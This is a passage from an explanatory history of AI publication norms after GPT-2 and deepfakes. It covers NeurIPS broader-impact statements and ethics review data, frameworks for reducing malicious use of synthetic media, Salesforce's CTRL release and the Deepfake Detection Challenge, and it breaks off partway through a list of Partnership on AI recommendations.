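Hecht and colleagues proposed the idea before GPT-2 was released, in the March 2018 post that criticised researchers for praising deepfakes. They wanted to change peer review, in which other researchers read a paper and advise whether to publish it. Reviewers would insist that papers and grant applications cover negative effects as well as positive ones, with evidence for both. The post compared computing researchers to a medical profession that wrote about the benefits of treatments and ignored the side effects. Under the proposal, a paper on generative models (models that produce images, sound or text) would have to discuss possible harm to democratic discourse and to privacy.

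Because nobody can list every possible use of a technique, Hecht and colleagues suggested that authors start by covering any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. Deepfakes easily met this test, since Reddit had closed its deepfakes forum the month before. But the test leaves out harms that journalists have not noticed yet, where an early warning from a researcher would be most useful.

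Hecht and colleagues did not want conferences to reject papers for being harmful. If a paper seemed likely to do more harm than good, they wanted its authors to suggest technologies or policies that might reduce the harm. If those would not reduce it enough, the conference should still publish the paper, but employers should count a habit of harmful research against a researcher, as they would plagiarism. They were stricter about grants, because they thought nobody was entitled to public money for research that would hurt the public. Their recommendation covered what authors write in their papers and did not require anyone to withhold code or weights.

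They expected authors to object that nobody can predict how people will use research. They replied that authors already predict benefits, and that a paper that predicts only benefits is less rigorous than one that also considers harms. They also expected some authors to copy stock phrases, but thought even this would improve on papers that almost never considered harm.

### What NeurIPS required in 2020

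*The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to* (Ofer, 2020), posted on the forum LessWrong, quoted the conference's new rule. Authors had to include a statement of their work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and discuss both positive and negative outcomes. If a paper was very theoretical, its authors could write that the question did not apply. The statement did not count towards the page limit.

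NeurIPS asked reviewers to check whether the statement was adequate, but it would not reject a paper solely because the statement was poor. The same year, it introduced a separate ethics review, in which reviewers could flag a paper that worried them. If the paper also had strong technical reviews, the organisers sent it to a group of ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes both the rule and the review.

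Thirteen papers reached that stage, or about one in 700 submissions. According to the organisers' account, quoted on the blog Computational Complexity (2021), NeurIPS rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. Some authors had to rewrite the impact section to discuss risks more clearly, and others had to remove problematic datasets.

*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, by Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, later said that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021. The four rejections contradict this. The confusion probably comes from the rule that a paper could not be rejected for a poor impact statement, which did not prevent rejection when the research itself raised serious concerns.

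Prunkl and colleagues compared the NeurIPS rule with older kinds of oversight. University ethics boards review research on human subjects before it starts, and some funders ask about social impact when researchers apply for money. NeurIPS asked for impact statements after the research was finished. By then, authors could still describe the work differently or withhold the code, but it was too late to choose another project.

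### How much did deepfakes have to do with it?

The 2018 proposal led fairly directly to the 2020 rule. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, note that NeurIPS gave authors little specific guidance beyond referring them to an article by Brent Hecht, the proposal's lead author. Hecht also spoke about ethics in peer review at a workshop that NeurIPS hosted that December. So the organisers knew the work of Hecht, who had named deepfakes as a reason to act.

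The organisers' explanation was much broader. Prunkl and colleagues quote them as saying that researchers should consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as beneficial applications. Deepfakes are a nefarious use, but so is surveillance, and a "consequence of failure" could be a wrong diagnosis from a medical system. The rule also applied to every paper. If the organisers had mainly been worried about synthetic media, they could have asked for statements only from authors working on generative models.

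On the workshop's website, the organisers linked the new rules to concerns about harmful research and about how researchers conducted their work, including work published at NeurIPS (NeurIPS, 2020). They also described "a larger reckoning with the role of AI in perpetuating injustice". The speakers included an Amazon Mechanical Turk worker, and a panel discussed controversial applications of AI. Abuhamad and Rheault presented a paper there that opened with examples of pressure on the field, including calls to ban face recognition.

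Worries about synthetic media reached the workshop through language models. One panel, which included Miles Brundage of OpenAI, used text-processing research as its case study in responsible publication. The organisers also invited papers on "gated or staged release". The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, co-hosted the day as part of its work on publication norms, according to Campbell (2021) in *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*.

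What authors wrote in their statements also suggests that synthetic media was a minor concern for most of them. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a sample of 300 statements from the 2020 conference and sorted the contents into themes. They found these areas of impact, among others:

| Area of impact | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Bias | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
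| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Interpretability (whether people can understand a model's decisions) | 10% |
| Labour | 6% |
| Media and misinformation | 6% |

Four times as many authors wrote about bias as about media and misinformation. But most NeurIPS papers have nothing to do with generating media, so the 6 percent of statements that discussed media and misinformation could represent a large share of the papers where the subject was relevant. The figures also reflect authors' concerns after the rule came in, so they are only indirect evidence of why the organisers introduced it.

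Deepfakes and other synthetic media were one of the campaign's clearest examples of misuse, but NeurIPS would probably have adopted a similar rule without them. Much of the campaign's support came from concern about bias, surveillance and harm to workers. Hecht and colleagues listed jobs, privacy and low pay among their concerns, and any of these would have supported the same proposal. Funders such as the US National Science Foundation already required statements about broader impacts, and NeurIPS had hosted workshops on ethics every year since 2018.

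### What authors wrote

Prunkl and colleagues drew on experience in other fields to predict what the statements might do. They hoped that authors would foresee more of the effects of their work, act on what they foresaw, reflect more on their research, and help the field see where it agreed and disagreed about risks. They feared that the statements would be poor, make ethics look trivial, and lead researchers to resent the whole subject. They also feared that authors who played down the risks would create a false sense of security.

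In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) tested some of these predictions on all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS published in 2020. They extracted every statement with software and read the short ones to see whether authors had really answered. The average statement was 169 words long, and the median was 138. About 10 percent of authors opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25 percent for theory papers, but most theorists wrote a statement even though they had permission not to.

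The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, was 4,337 words, more than 25 times the average. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use. Several of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis, and few other research groups could spare people for that.

Researchers in computer vision, the field that works on images and video, wrote impact statements averaging 166 words. Language researchers averaged 340, or 223 without the GPT-3 paper. Computer vision is the field closest to deepfakes, but its statements were no longer than average. Those from language researchers, who had just argued about GPT-2, were considerably longer. The GPT-2 debate may have had some influence, but the comparison rests on only 35 language papers, and computer vision covers many subjects besides faces.

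Authors also tended to emphasize benefits over harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 words with meanings like "positive" in each statement, and 3.6 with meanings like "negative". They call this a crude measure, because an author can describe a benefit without using any such word. But Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read their sample closely, also found authors who left out negative effects or said there were none.

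Abuhamad and Rheault's survey helps explain why many statements were thin. They circulated an anonymous questionnaire through research channels and social media. Of the 50 people who answered, 37 had submitted a paper to NeurIPS, and the vast majority of these spent less than two hours on the statement. More than three-quarters believed it had no effect on the decision about their paper, and almost 90 percent found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said the main value of the exercise was that it had made them reflect.

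People with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer, so the survey cannot show how common each view was. Its findings on effort fit the short statements that Ashurst and colleagues found, since an author who expects nobody to read a statement closely has little reason to spend a day on it.

Some authors may have tried and found the task too hard. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) looked at 35 early statements and argued that foreseeing harm is hard. Prunkl and colleagues describe a similar problem in an earlier British experiment, which required nanoscience researchers to list the risks of their projects when they applied for funding. Most listed minor risks, such as those to laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. They said afterwards that they had felt unequipped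 for the task. The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other disciplines, whereas 31 of the 37 NeurIPS authors in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey wrote their statements without outside help.

### From statement to checklist

The organisers of the 2021 NeurIPS conference surveyed authors and dropped the separate statement. Ashurst and colleagues quote the organisers' explanation that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and "more flexibility in how they discuss this in their papers". Authors now filled in a checklist that asked whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society, and that also covered matters such as reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work). They could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit, which NeurIPS raised by one page.

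The change gives a rough test of how much the original rule had achieved. Liu and colleagues searched the 2,334 papers from 2021 for phrases such as "broader impact" and "negative impact", and found a discussion of social effects in 32.9 percent. A year earlier, about 90 percent of authors had written a statement. The two figures come from different methods, and a phrase search can miss some discussions, although Liu and colleagues found none when they checked a dozen of the excluded papers. The drop is too large for these problems to explain. Most authors had written about social effects because the rule required it, and doing so for one year did not make it a habit.

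NeurIPS still uses the checklist, which still mentions deepfakes. In its paper template, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors to point out any direct path from their work to a harmful use, such as better generative models helping people make deepfakes for disinformation. Authors do not need to mention that a general method for training neural networks could also help people train deepfake models faster.

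This is a sensible way to avoid thousands of identical warnings, but it overlooks how important general tools were to the spread of deepfakes. FakeApp ran on TensorFlow, and a researcher who improved such a tool today would have nothing to declare. The example is also about disinformation, although early deepfakes were mainly pornography. In its handbook's code of ethics, NeurIPS (2026) asks researchers to consider fraud, harassment and the impersonation of public figures, but it does not name sexual images made without consent.

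The checklist also covers release. NeurIPS lists "gated release of models", or giving a model only to people who meet certain conditions, among the ways authors could reduce harm. Another question is whether the paper describes safeguards for models or data with a high risk of misuse, such as language models and image generators. Suitable safeguards include usage rules, limits on access and filters that block unsafe output.

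NeurIPS has also made it easier for a laboratory to publish a paper without releasing the model's weights. Its reproducibility standard requires researchers who present a new model to give others some way to check the results. They can meet this requirement with structured access, running the model on their own computers and, if they choose, limiting it to registered users.

None of these requirements forces researchers to hold back a model. NeurIPS rejects papers submitted without the checklist, but says that answering "no" to a question is generally not grounds for rejection. It asks only for a "best faith effort" on safeguards. It also lets authors post preprints before review, so a method may already be public by the time a reviewer objects to it.

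### What the ethics reviewers caught

NeurIPS kept and expanded its ethics review after the change to a checklist. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that they recruited 105 ethics reviewers and that ordinary reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. They wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive". NeurIPS accepted eight papers on condition that their authors dealt with ethical problems, and all of them did. It rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time.

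Synthetic media was more prominent here than in the authors' own statements. Bengio and colleagues begin their list of common problems with models that could generate realistic fake content for misinformation campaigns. They mention text, images, faces and voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's. The complaint was usually that the authors had not thought enough about misuse, and the usual remedy was to add a discussion of it.

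But reviewers were not good at spotting such papers. Late in the process, the organisers searched the submissions for keywords and found unflagged papers on generating faces or voices. The first deepfakes had appeared almost four years earlier, and newspapers had covered the subject heavily.

An experiment within the 2021 conference shows how inconsistent the flagging was. Two separate committees each reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been

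23 × 22 / 882 ≈ 0.6 papers.

Both committees flagged the same three papers, which is more than chance would predict, but each missed about six in seven of the papers the other flagged. Whether a paper received an ethics review therefore depended largely on who read it.

The ethics reviewers disagreed with each other too. Bengio and colleagues' percentages imply that when two ethics reviewers read the same paper, both saw an ethical problem about 39 percent of the time, neither did about 35 percent of the time, and they disagreed the remaining 26 percent of the time. Some of the papers without a problem had been flagged only because reviewers disliked them. This makes the lower acceptance rate for flagged papers, 16 percent against 25.6 percent overall, hard to interpret.

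Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. Reviewers recommended adding something to the paper in two-thirds of the reviews and removing something in 6 percent. The sample leaves out 215 rejected papers whose reviews stayed private, so it may make the process look gentler than it was.

Some reviewers excused a paper because its risks were common to its whole field. One reviewer of a paper on conditional GANs, which let the user specify what kind of image to generate, accepted that people could misuse them but thought this was not specific to the paper and was no reason to reject it. But a reviewer of another image-generation paper argued that anyone who advances a field inherits its ethical problems.

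Both reviewers had a point. It would be unfair to reject one paper for a risk that hundreds of others share. But if every paper makes fake images a little better and reviewers compare each one only with the existing state of the art, they will never object to the combined improvement. OpenAI faced the same problem when it compared the full GPT-2 with the previous release, a model about half the size.

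NeurIPS continued to flag submissions in later years, 474 (4.37 percent) in 2022 and 502 (3.77 percent) in 2023 (NeurIPS, 2023). It published its code of ethics before the 2023 review began, which gave reviewers a common standard.

Other conferences adopted similar processes, including several in computer vision and language research. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) reports that the language research conference accepted seven papers conditionally, six of which eventually got in. Most of the conditions concerned research on human subjects and whether the authors had followed websites' rules when they collected data. Such questions about how researchers did the work are much easier to settle than whether somebody might misuse the result.

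ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that EMNLP, another large natural language processing conference, would publish each accepted paper's completed checklist, which includes a question on potential impacts. This lets readers compare what authors declared with what they released.

### Did anyone do different research?

These studies show that the rules changed what researchers wrote. They offer very little evidence that researchers chose different projects or released less.

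Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring action. They searched a random sample of 231 of the discussions from 2021 for steps to reduce a harm. Authors proposed a step in 26 of them (11 percent) and had carried one out in five (2.2 percent). One of the five was a faster algorithm that reduced the energy needed to train a model. Faster algorithms are useful anyway, so its authors may well have developed it without thinking about an impact statement.

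Authors wrote about malicious users in 33 of the 231 discussions (14 percent), and deepfakes were a recurring example. Liu and colleagues thought that authors often treated such misuse as beyond their control. Others left the problem to the people who would apply the method, or to future research. An author who wrote that criminals might misuse a model could meet the request to discuss harm and still publish the model without safeguards.

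Ethics review produced more concrete changes. In one case that Liu and colleagues describe, the authors agreed to replace 80 Million Tiny Images, an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn. They did so because a reviewer objected, not because they had written a statement. The change also concerned the data used in the research, whereas the debate about deepfakes was mostly about what the research produced.

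No study in this group compared researchers who had to write statements with similar researchers who did not, or followed authors to see what they worked on next. Nanayakkara and colleagues could not tell from the statements they studied whether anyone's research had changed. Studying published papers would also miss the strongest effect, because a researcher who abandoned a project after thinking about its harms would have no conference paper, and so no statement to count.

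The requirement could therefore have had some influence that these methods would miss. A large effect seems unlikely, because most of the surveyed authors spent less than two hours on the task after finishing the research, and most authors stopped writing about social effects once NeurIPS made it optional. Jack Poulson, founder of the watchdog group Tech Inquiry, was more hopeful in a 2020 news report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. He saw value "even in getting people to think about these things" and thought the policy could help change the field's culture. Finding out whether it did would require interviewing researchers about the projects they dropped and the models they decided not to release.

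## The case for restraint and the guidance it produced

Many who defended OpenAI in 2019 did not think GPT-2 was very dangerous. They thought the field would one day build something that was, and should learn how to hold research back before then. According to CSET's *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, people working on AI policy largely welcomed OpenAI's attempt to start developing norms. Many machine learning researchers, however, thought OpenAI was trying to create hype.

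Over the next three years, this way of thinking led to a good deal of guidance for researchers and companies, almost none of it binding.

### Practising on a model that was not very dangerous

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, put the argument most directly in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient. He called GPT-2 a "good toy example" because withholding it would have real effects but mistakes would not be catastrophic, so the field could use it to work out rules for harder cases. He accepted that nobody was talking about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, but wrote that "we shouldn't wait until we reach that point to start asking these questions".

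Zelikman did expect some harm from GPT-2, mainly from astroturfing, which means faking public support. When the US Federal Communications Commission decided to end its net neutrality rules, somebody flooded it with fake comments in favour, but people could spot the fakes because they were nearly identical. GPT-2 could cheaply write any number of different comments, whereas paying people to write them is slow and expensive.

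But he also expected somebody to put a copy of the model online within a few months, and he noted that the governments and large companies with the most to gain from it could build their own. He thought withholding it would give lawmakers some time and, above all, get people talking. He would have supported a fixed delay if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the problem before it ran out, but he did not, and he thought a flat refusal would make more of an impression. He argued for restraint largely as a way to send a signal, and he wanted laws to follow because he did not expect the field to regulate itself.

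OpenAI had more practical reasons to start early. Solaiman and colleagues expected that people would need less and less skill and money to use language models, for helpful or harmful purposes. They also pointed out that the effect of one laboratory's decision to publish often depends on what other laboratories decide. Before it announced GPT-2, OpenAI did not know whether anyone else would soon publish something similar. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories set up ways to discuss unpublished work with each other. Competitors need time to build the trust this requires, and a laboratory that waits until it has a dangerous model will probably not have enough.

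In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2019) wrote that researchers can always publish research later, but that "once released, it cannot be reined in". She did not conclude that they should withhold anything that might be harmful. Nobody can predict every misuse, so applying that rule strictly would prevent almost all publication. She wanted the field to agree on principles in advance, because when the time comes to decide, commercial and political pressures favour immediate, concrete benefits over distant, vague risks.

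Crootof listed ten factors for researchers to weigh, going well beyond OpenAI's focus on deliberate misuse and bias. They include how permanent the harm would be, what benefits the world would lose if the work stayed private, and whether victims would find out about the harm and be able to trace it and get redress. The last of these matters a great deal for sexual deepfakes, which OpenAI had not mentioned when it explained its decision.

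She also thought OpenAI's example was already working. She called the company a "norm entrepreneur", a term for someone who tries to get others to accept a new standard of behaviour, and gave several examples from the eight months after the announcement:

- Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, limited its release of a chatbot and described how people could misuse it.
- The developers of Grover, a text generator similar to GPT-2, held back a large version, partly because of OpenAI's argument.
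- AI21 Labs released a model no larger than the versions of GPT-2 and Grover that were already public.
- Connor Leahy, a student who had replicated the full GPT-2, planned to publish it and then decided not to, in order to help establish the norm.

This is good evidence that OpenAI influenced how other people released text generators in 2019, but weaker evidence about whether they would follow its example when more money was at stake.

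The argument that caution over GPT-2 was useful practice for handling dangerous models can hold even if GPT-2 itself was not dangerous. But it assumes that dangerous models will eventually arrive and that the lessons will carry over to them, which is not guaranteed. OpenAI could watch what people did with one size of GPT-2 before releasing the next, but a developer whose smallest useful model is already dangerous could not learn much that way. The practice also has to have few drawbacks, and one risk is that people who decide a warning was exaggerated may ignore the next one.

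Crootof recognised that a company could also use safety as a pretext for keeping valuable work to itself. She argued that the company should explain what its system can do and why it is withholding the system, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. This is better than nothing, but it works least well when a developer withholds the most. In February 2019, outsiders had to judge the full GPT-2 largely from samples OpenAI had hand-picked.

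### How a voice-cloning paper could help a criminal

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, July 2019) was the most detailed attempt to turn these arguments into a method. Ovadya and Whittlestone set out how research can lead to harm and what a laboratory can do about it at each stage, but they did not say what researchers should withhold. Their main example is voice cloning, the use of software to imitate a particular person's voice, which is useful for translation and audio editing but also for scams, political propaganda and market manipulation.

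They distinguish three hazards, which help different kinds of people:

- A product hazard is software that someone can use for harm as it is, such as a free voice-cloning program. It helps people with few technical skills or only a weak motive.
- A data hazard is detailed information or output, such as a trained model or its code. It helps people who have some technical skill but cannot hire good researchers.
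- An attention hazard is research or publicity that gives someone a harmful idea, such as cloning a voice for phishing. It helps people who had not realised the technology would be useful to them.

A measure that reduces one hazard can make another worse. Researchers could reduce the attention hazard by not telling journalists how criminals might use cloned voices, but telephone companies may not spend money on making caller numbers harder to fake unless the public is worried. OpenAI faced this problem in 2019, when press coverage of its warning seems to have prompted some of the online discussion about misusing GPT-2.

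A new capability also has to get through several stages before it does much damage. Criminals must know about it, put it to use and find it worth continuing. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe nine factors that affect this:

| Stage | Factor | Example with voice cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Whether criminals notice | People who already edit voice clips for propaganda are more likely to notice |
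| Awareness | Whether they can persuade those who control the money | A scammer may have to convince a boss that it works |
| Deployment | Skills | The job may need a machine learning expert, a programmer or neither |
| Deployment | Ease of reproduction | Published papers, code and models may be enough to rebuild the system |
| Deployment | Ease of modification | Someone may be able to remove a watermark or a consent check |
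| Deployment | Fit with existing methods | Phone scams already exist, and a cloned voice fits into them easily |
| Deployment | Surroundings | US callers can easily fake a relative's phone number |
| Sustained use | Actual returns | Criminals may give up if the fakes are easy to detect |
| Sustained use | Ability to measure returns | They may also give up if they cannot tell whether the fakes are helping |

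Researchers have a lot of control over how easily others can reproduce or modify their system, but they can't control whether callers can fake a phone number. For this reason, Ovadya and Whittlestone say that release practices may not be the most important way to reduce misuse. The choice of what to research also matters.

They give synthetic faces as an example of a barrier disappearing. People with the right skills had been able to generate fairly realistic faces for more than a year before websites appeared that produced one instantly for anybody. Fake social media accounts had often used photographs of real people, which an investigator could find with a reverse image search. A generated face has no original to find, and it fits into the existing business of making fake accounts.

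A capability is much harder to deal with once it has become easy to use and profitable to misuse. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the "access ratchet", because people can rarely undo wider access to a technology. They use the idea to answer researchers who say that a technique must be safe because nobody has misused it yet. Such a technique could be years from causing harm, or it could cause harm as soon as someone builds a convenient app. Face2Face, the system for controlling a face in a video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy product, which made misuse far less likely.

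Developers cannot take back model weights once they have released them, which is a strong argument for offering structured access instead. But even structured access is only partly reversible, because if a company shuts down a voice-cloning service, criminals will still know that voice cloning works.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also worried about a "disinformation ratchet". A political group might use synthetic media to win power, then use that power to spread more disinformation and block attempts to stop it. This is much more speculative than a phone scam, but they included it because such indirect harms could matter more in the long run, and because delaying a technology might give society time to build defences.

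### Four reasons it might not work

Ovadya and Whittlestone conceded that limiting access to research faces four serious problems.

They call the first the composition problem, in which two pieces of research that are harmless separately can become dangerous together. For example, one group might publish a method for learning a voice from a few seconds of speech, and another a program that holds natural phone conversations. A reviewer of either paper alone may see little to object to, but a fraudster could combine the method and the program.

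The slow drip problem is that research often advances in small steps, with no obvious point at which it becomes dangerous. OpenAI and the NeurIPS ethics reviewers both faced this problem when they compared a new model only with the ones just before it.

The conflation problem arises when the legitimate goal of a whole field is also what an attacker wants. Dialogue researchers, for example, want to build a machine that can hold a convincing conversation. People could use such a machine to support lonely people or to manipulate millions of voters, and the paper describing it has no separate harmful part to leave out.

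Finally, there is the defector problem. If some laboratories agree not to publish, others may ignore the agreement and gain a competitive advantage.

These objections nearly rule out any plan to keep a capability out of criminals' hands permanently. Ovadya and Whittlestone reply that release practices could still reduce harm by slowing misuse, a more modest aim. Restraint then makes sense only if somebody uses the extra time to prepare. If a laboratory delays a voice-cloning model by six months and banks and telephone companies do nothing in that time, it has mostly just delayed the useful applications along with the harmful ones.

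### Lessons from laboratories, hackers and ethics boards

Ovadya and Whittlestone took ideas from three areas that already had rules for risky work.

In biosafety, laboratories sort microorganisms into risk levels defined by organisations such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and each level has its own precautions. Scientists can handle the least dangerous microorganisms on an open bench, while work with Ebola requires airlocks, special clothing and special waste disposal. Laboratories also have safety officers, training and outside inspections.

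Ovadya and Whittlestone borrowed from computer security the practice of coordinated disclosure, which means warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public, and the use of organisations to manage that process. They took the idea of matching scrutiny to risk from institutional review boards, which protect people who take part in research. A board may exempt a study, review it quickly or review it in full, and it can suspend a study it has already approved.

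A machine learning version might include risk levels for research, outside experts to assess it, training for researchers and a body to coordinate releases. Ovadya and Whittlestone did not claim that all these practices work well in their original fields, and said it would be valuable to check.

They also described many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A laboratory can choose what to release, when, and to whom. It might wait for a fixed date, reassess the risk every two months, or hold a model back until someone else publishes a similar one. It might give access to anyone who asks and passes a check. For systems that can impersonate people, they suggested requiring the person's consent, adding watermarks, and keeping a central record of every alteration.

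Some of this guidance would make research more open. Laboratories were already withholding work on their own initiative, and researchers were vetting people who asked for their models by looking up the requesters on Google. Ovadya and Whittlestone proposed a shared vetting system, which could let researchers share work they would otherwise have withheld.

The Partnership on AI identified an important weakness in the comparison with computer security on the web page for its publication project. Microsoft can fix a flaw that someone finds in Windows, but a person who finds a way to make realistic fake video has nobody obvious to tell, because the vulnerability is in human eyesight. A laboratory could warn the people who build deepfake detectors, but it would first have to work out which of them were genuine.

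Voice cloning fits the comparison better because banks that identify customers by voice can change how they verify identity, and telephone companies can make caller numbers harder to fake. So the value of advance notice depends on the type of fake and is probably lowest for video meant to deceive the general public.

The comparisons with biology and ethics boards have a different problem. A review board can stop a study, but in 2019 nobody outside a machine learning laboratory had that power over its models.

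### Dinner with OpenAI

The Partnership on AI was best placed to turn such ideas into shared practice because its members included many of the companies involved. In early March 2019, a few weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, it held a dinner with OpenAI to discuss whether laboratories should review research before publishing it. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) describes the dinner.

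The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and had to decide whether to publish a hypothetical breakthrough, including the paper, code, training data and trained model. One case was about generating video, and others were about finding software flaws automatically, holding conversations and understanding text. Although GPT-2 prompted the exercise, synthetic media was an important part of it.

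Many guests thought it was easier to prevent misuse while designing a project than after finishing it. They doubted that a single laboratory could stop a result from coming out, and preferred to consider how long to delay it and what to do in the meantime. Some said that leaks to the press could force a laboratory to publish before it was ready.

Afterwards, Leibowicz and colleagues surveyed 20 AI researchers, a sample they called unscientific. Some thought openness was still best in almost all cases, some thought review before publication might be useful, and others preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field restricted publication, everyone should follow the same rules.

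In June 2019, OpenAI and the Partnership began a longer project on publication norms. The project's page lists release options much like Ovadya and Whittlestone's, along with questions for researchers to consider before publishing. For one question, researchers imagine that they regret publishing a year later and explain why, and for the next they imagine that they regret not publishing.

The page also addresses one practical reason researchers dislike waiting to publish, which is that somebody else may get the credit. It suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code calculated from the file that does not reveal its contents. When the researchers eventually release the paper, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the paper existed when the hash was published.

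The Partnership also proposed a pool of experts who would advise on difficult decisions under confidentiality agreements, perhaps with a stamp of approval for laboratories that followed their advice. The page was still online in September 2026, but nobody seems to have updated it much. It described the resources as works in progress and the 2020 NeurIPS rule on impact statements as recently announced.

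### Salesforce releases a larger model

The project's first test came in September 2019, when the software company Salesforce released a text generator called CTRL. With 1.63 billion parameters, it was slightly larger than the full GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding. Users could steer CTRL with control codes, labels for a type of text. The same opening words would lead to a product review with one code and a horror story with another. A dated web address in the style of a news site would produce a matching news article.

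Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, say they released all their trained models because openness and replication are central to science. Before the release, experts at the Partnership on AI reviewed the plan, and the team considered how people might misuse the model. Salesforce published the model with a code of conduct and some questions from early Partnership drafts, and asked users to email the company about how they were using the model.

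None of this could stop anyone from misusing CTRL. The team acknowledged that the code of conduct had "no legal force" and hoped it would encourage people to think. Salesforce planned to monitor how people used the model as well as wait for emails, but propagandists were unlikely to email the company. Salesforce also could not take back the weights once people had downloaded them, even if it discovered misuse.

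In *Pretrained AI Models*, three Salesforce researchers explained why they had not followed OpenAI's example (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019). They argued that scientists are bad at restraining themselves, especially when a whole field is competing for the same goal. AI researchers compare their models on public leaderboards, and when they beat one test, somebody introduces a harder one. People in such a race cannot easily step back and judge whether it is safe.

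They also thought OpenAI's restraint was very limited. It had restricted access to one model but had not stopped building others, and learning that something is possible often encourages competitors more than a detailed description of how to do it. They added that a model's developer cannot foresee how people will use it, and gave the example of the Model T Ford, which farmers used to power washing machines and saw wood.

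This is a good criticism of relying on a laboratory's own judgement, but a weaker argument for releasing everything. If users will find purposes nobody foresaw, and the developer cannot take the model back, that could just as well be a reason to release it more slowly. Salesforce's alternative was outside review, but the reviewers came from an organisation Salesforce belonged to and could not stop the release.

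Solaiman and colleagues describe Salesforce's release of CTRL as a trial of the Partnership's process, which OpenAI was also helping to develop. OpenAI withheld its model and Salesforce published a slightly larger one, so taking part evidently did not commit a company to any particular decision. Salesforce had thought carefully about the risks and reached a different conclusion, which shows that the defector problem can arise without a reckless competitor.

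In September 2026, Salesforce's *Model Cards for AI Model Transparency* still listed a model card for CTRL and one for a program that detects CTRL's text. A model card is a short document about how a model works and its ethical issues.

### A competition to detect deepfakes

The Partnership's other early project was directly about deepfakes. Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon were organising the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build software that could recognise fake videos, and the Partnership set up a steering committee to advise on it. According to WITNESS's *Governing Deepfakes Detection to Ensure Supports Global Needs*, the committee's first members included the BBC, *The New York Times*, Facebook, Microsoft and WITNESS itself, a human rights group that works with video.

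It is not clear how much power the committee had. Another member, XPRIZE, a foundation that runs innovation competitions, described the committee's job as "oversight and governance". Solaiman and colleagues wrote only that the companies used the committee to inform the competition's design. Two of the companies that ran the competition also sat on the committee, so it was not an independent regulator.

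The results suggest how difficult detection was. Facebook (now Meta) ranked the entries by their log loss on a private set of videos. A detector estimates the probability that each video is fake. If it assigns a probability q to the correct answer, its loss for that video is −ln(q), and its final score is the average loss over all the videos. Lower scores are better. A detector that is 99 percent sure of the wrong answer has q = 0.01 and a loss of about 4.6, so confident errors raise the score sharply.

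A detector that always answered 50 percent would score ln 2, or about 0.693. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, scored 0.428, which is equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of e^(−0.428), or about 65 percent, on every video. That is clearly better than guessing, but a newsroom could not have relied on the detector alone. The tenth-placed entry scored 0.451, so no team was far ahead.

The question of restraint also applies to deepfake detectors, because publishing one can help people who make fakes. They can alter a video slightly, run it through the detector and repeat until it passes. Journalists and human rights groups need good detectors, but a detector becomes easier to defeat as more people get access to it. *Governing Access to Synthetic Media Detection Technology* (Stray, Ovadya and colleagues, 2021) calls this the detection dilemma.

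The Partnership and WITNESS held a workshop with about 50 organisations on who should have access to deepfake detectors. Stray and colleagues describe six levels of access, from publishing the code and training data to keeping the detector private. At an intermediate level, a trusted organisation could run the detector for approved users and suspend any account that sent a suspicious number of queries. A local newspaper without access could send a video to a group that had it. Laboratories face much the same choices with a generator, but the harm from restricting a detector is easier to see. The people left without access are often journalists and activists in poorer countries, who are less likely to know anyone at a large technology company.

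Work on detection has continued. WITNESS (2025) reported that detectors can be very effective on clear, high-quality video, such as a deepfake of a former adviser to Ukraine's president speaking directly to the camera. It called for tools that also work in the varied conditions where people encounter fakes.

### From withholding research to discussing it

In May 2021, after two years of meetings, the project on publication norms produced its main result, the Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It made six recommendations:

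1. Researchers should explain a paper's contribution and purpose, its possible consequences, and how much computing power the work took.
2. They should make it normal to discuss consequences with colleagues.
3. Research leaders should review consequences early in a project.
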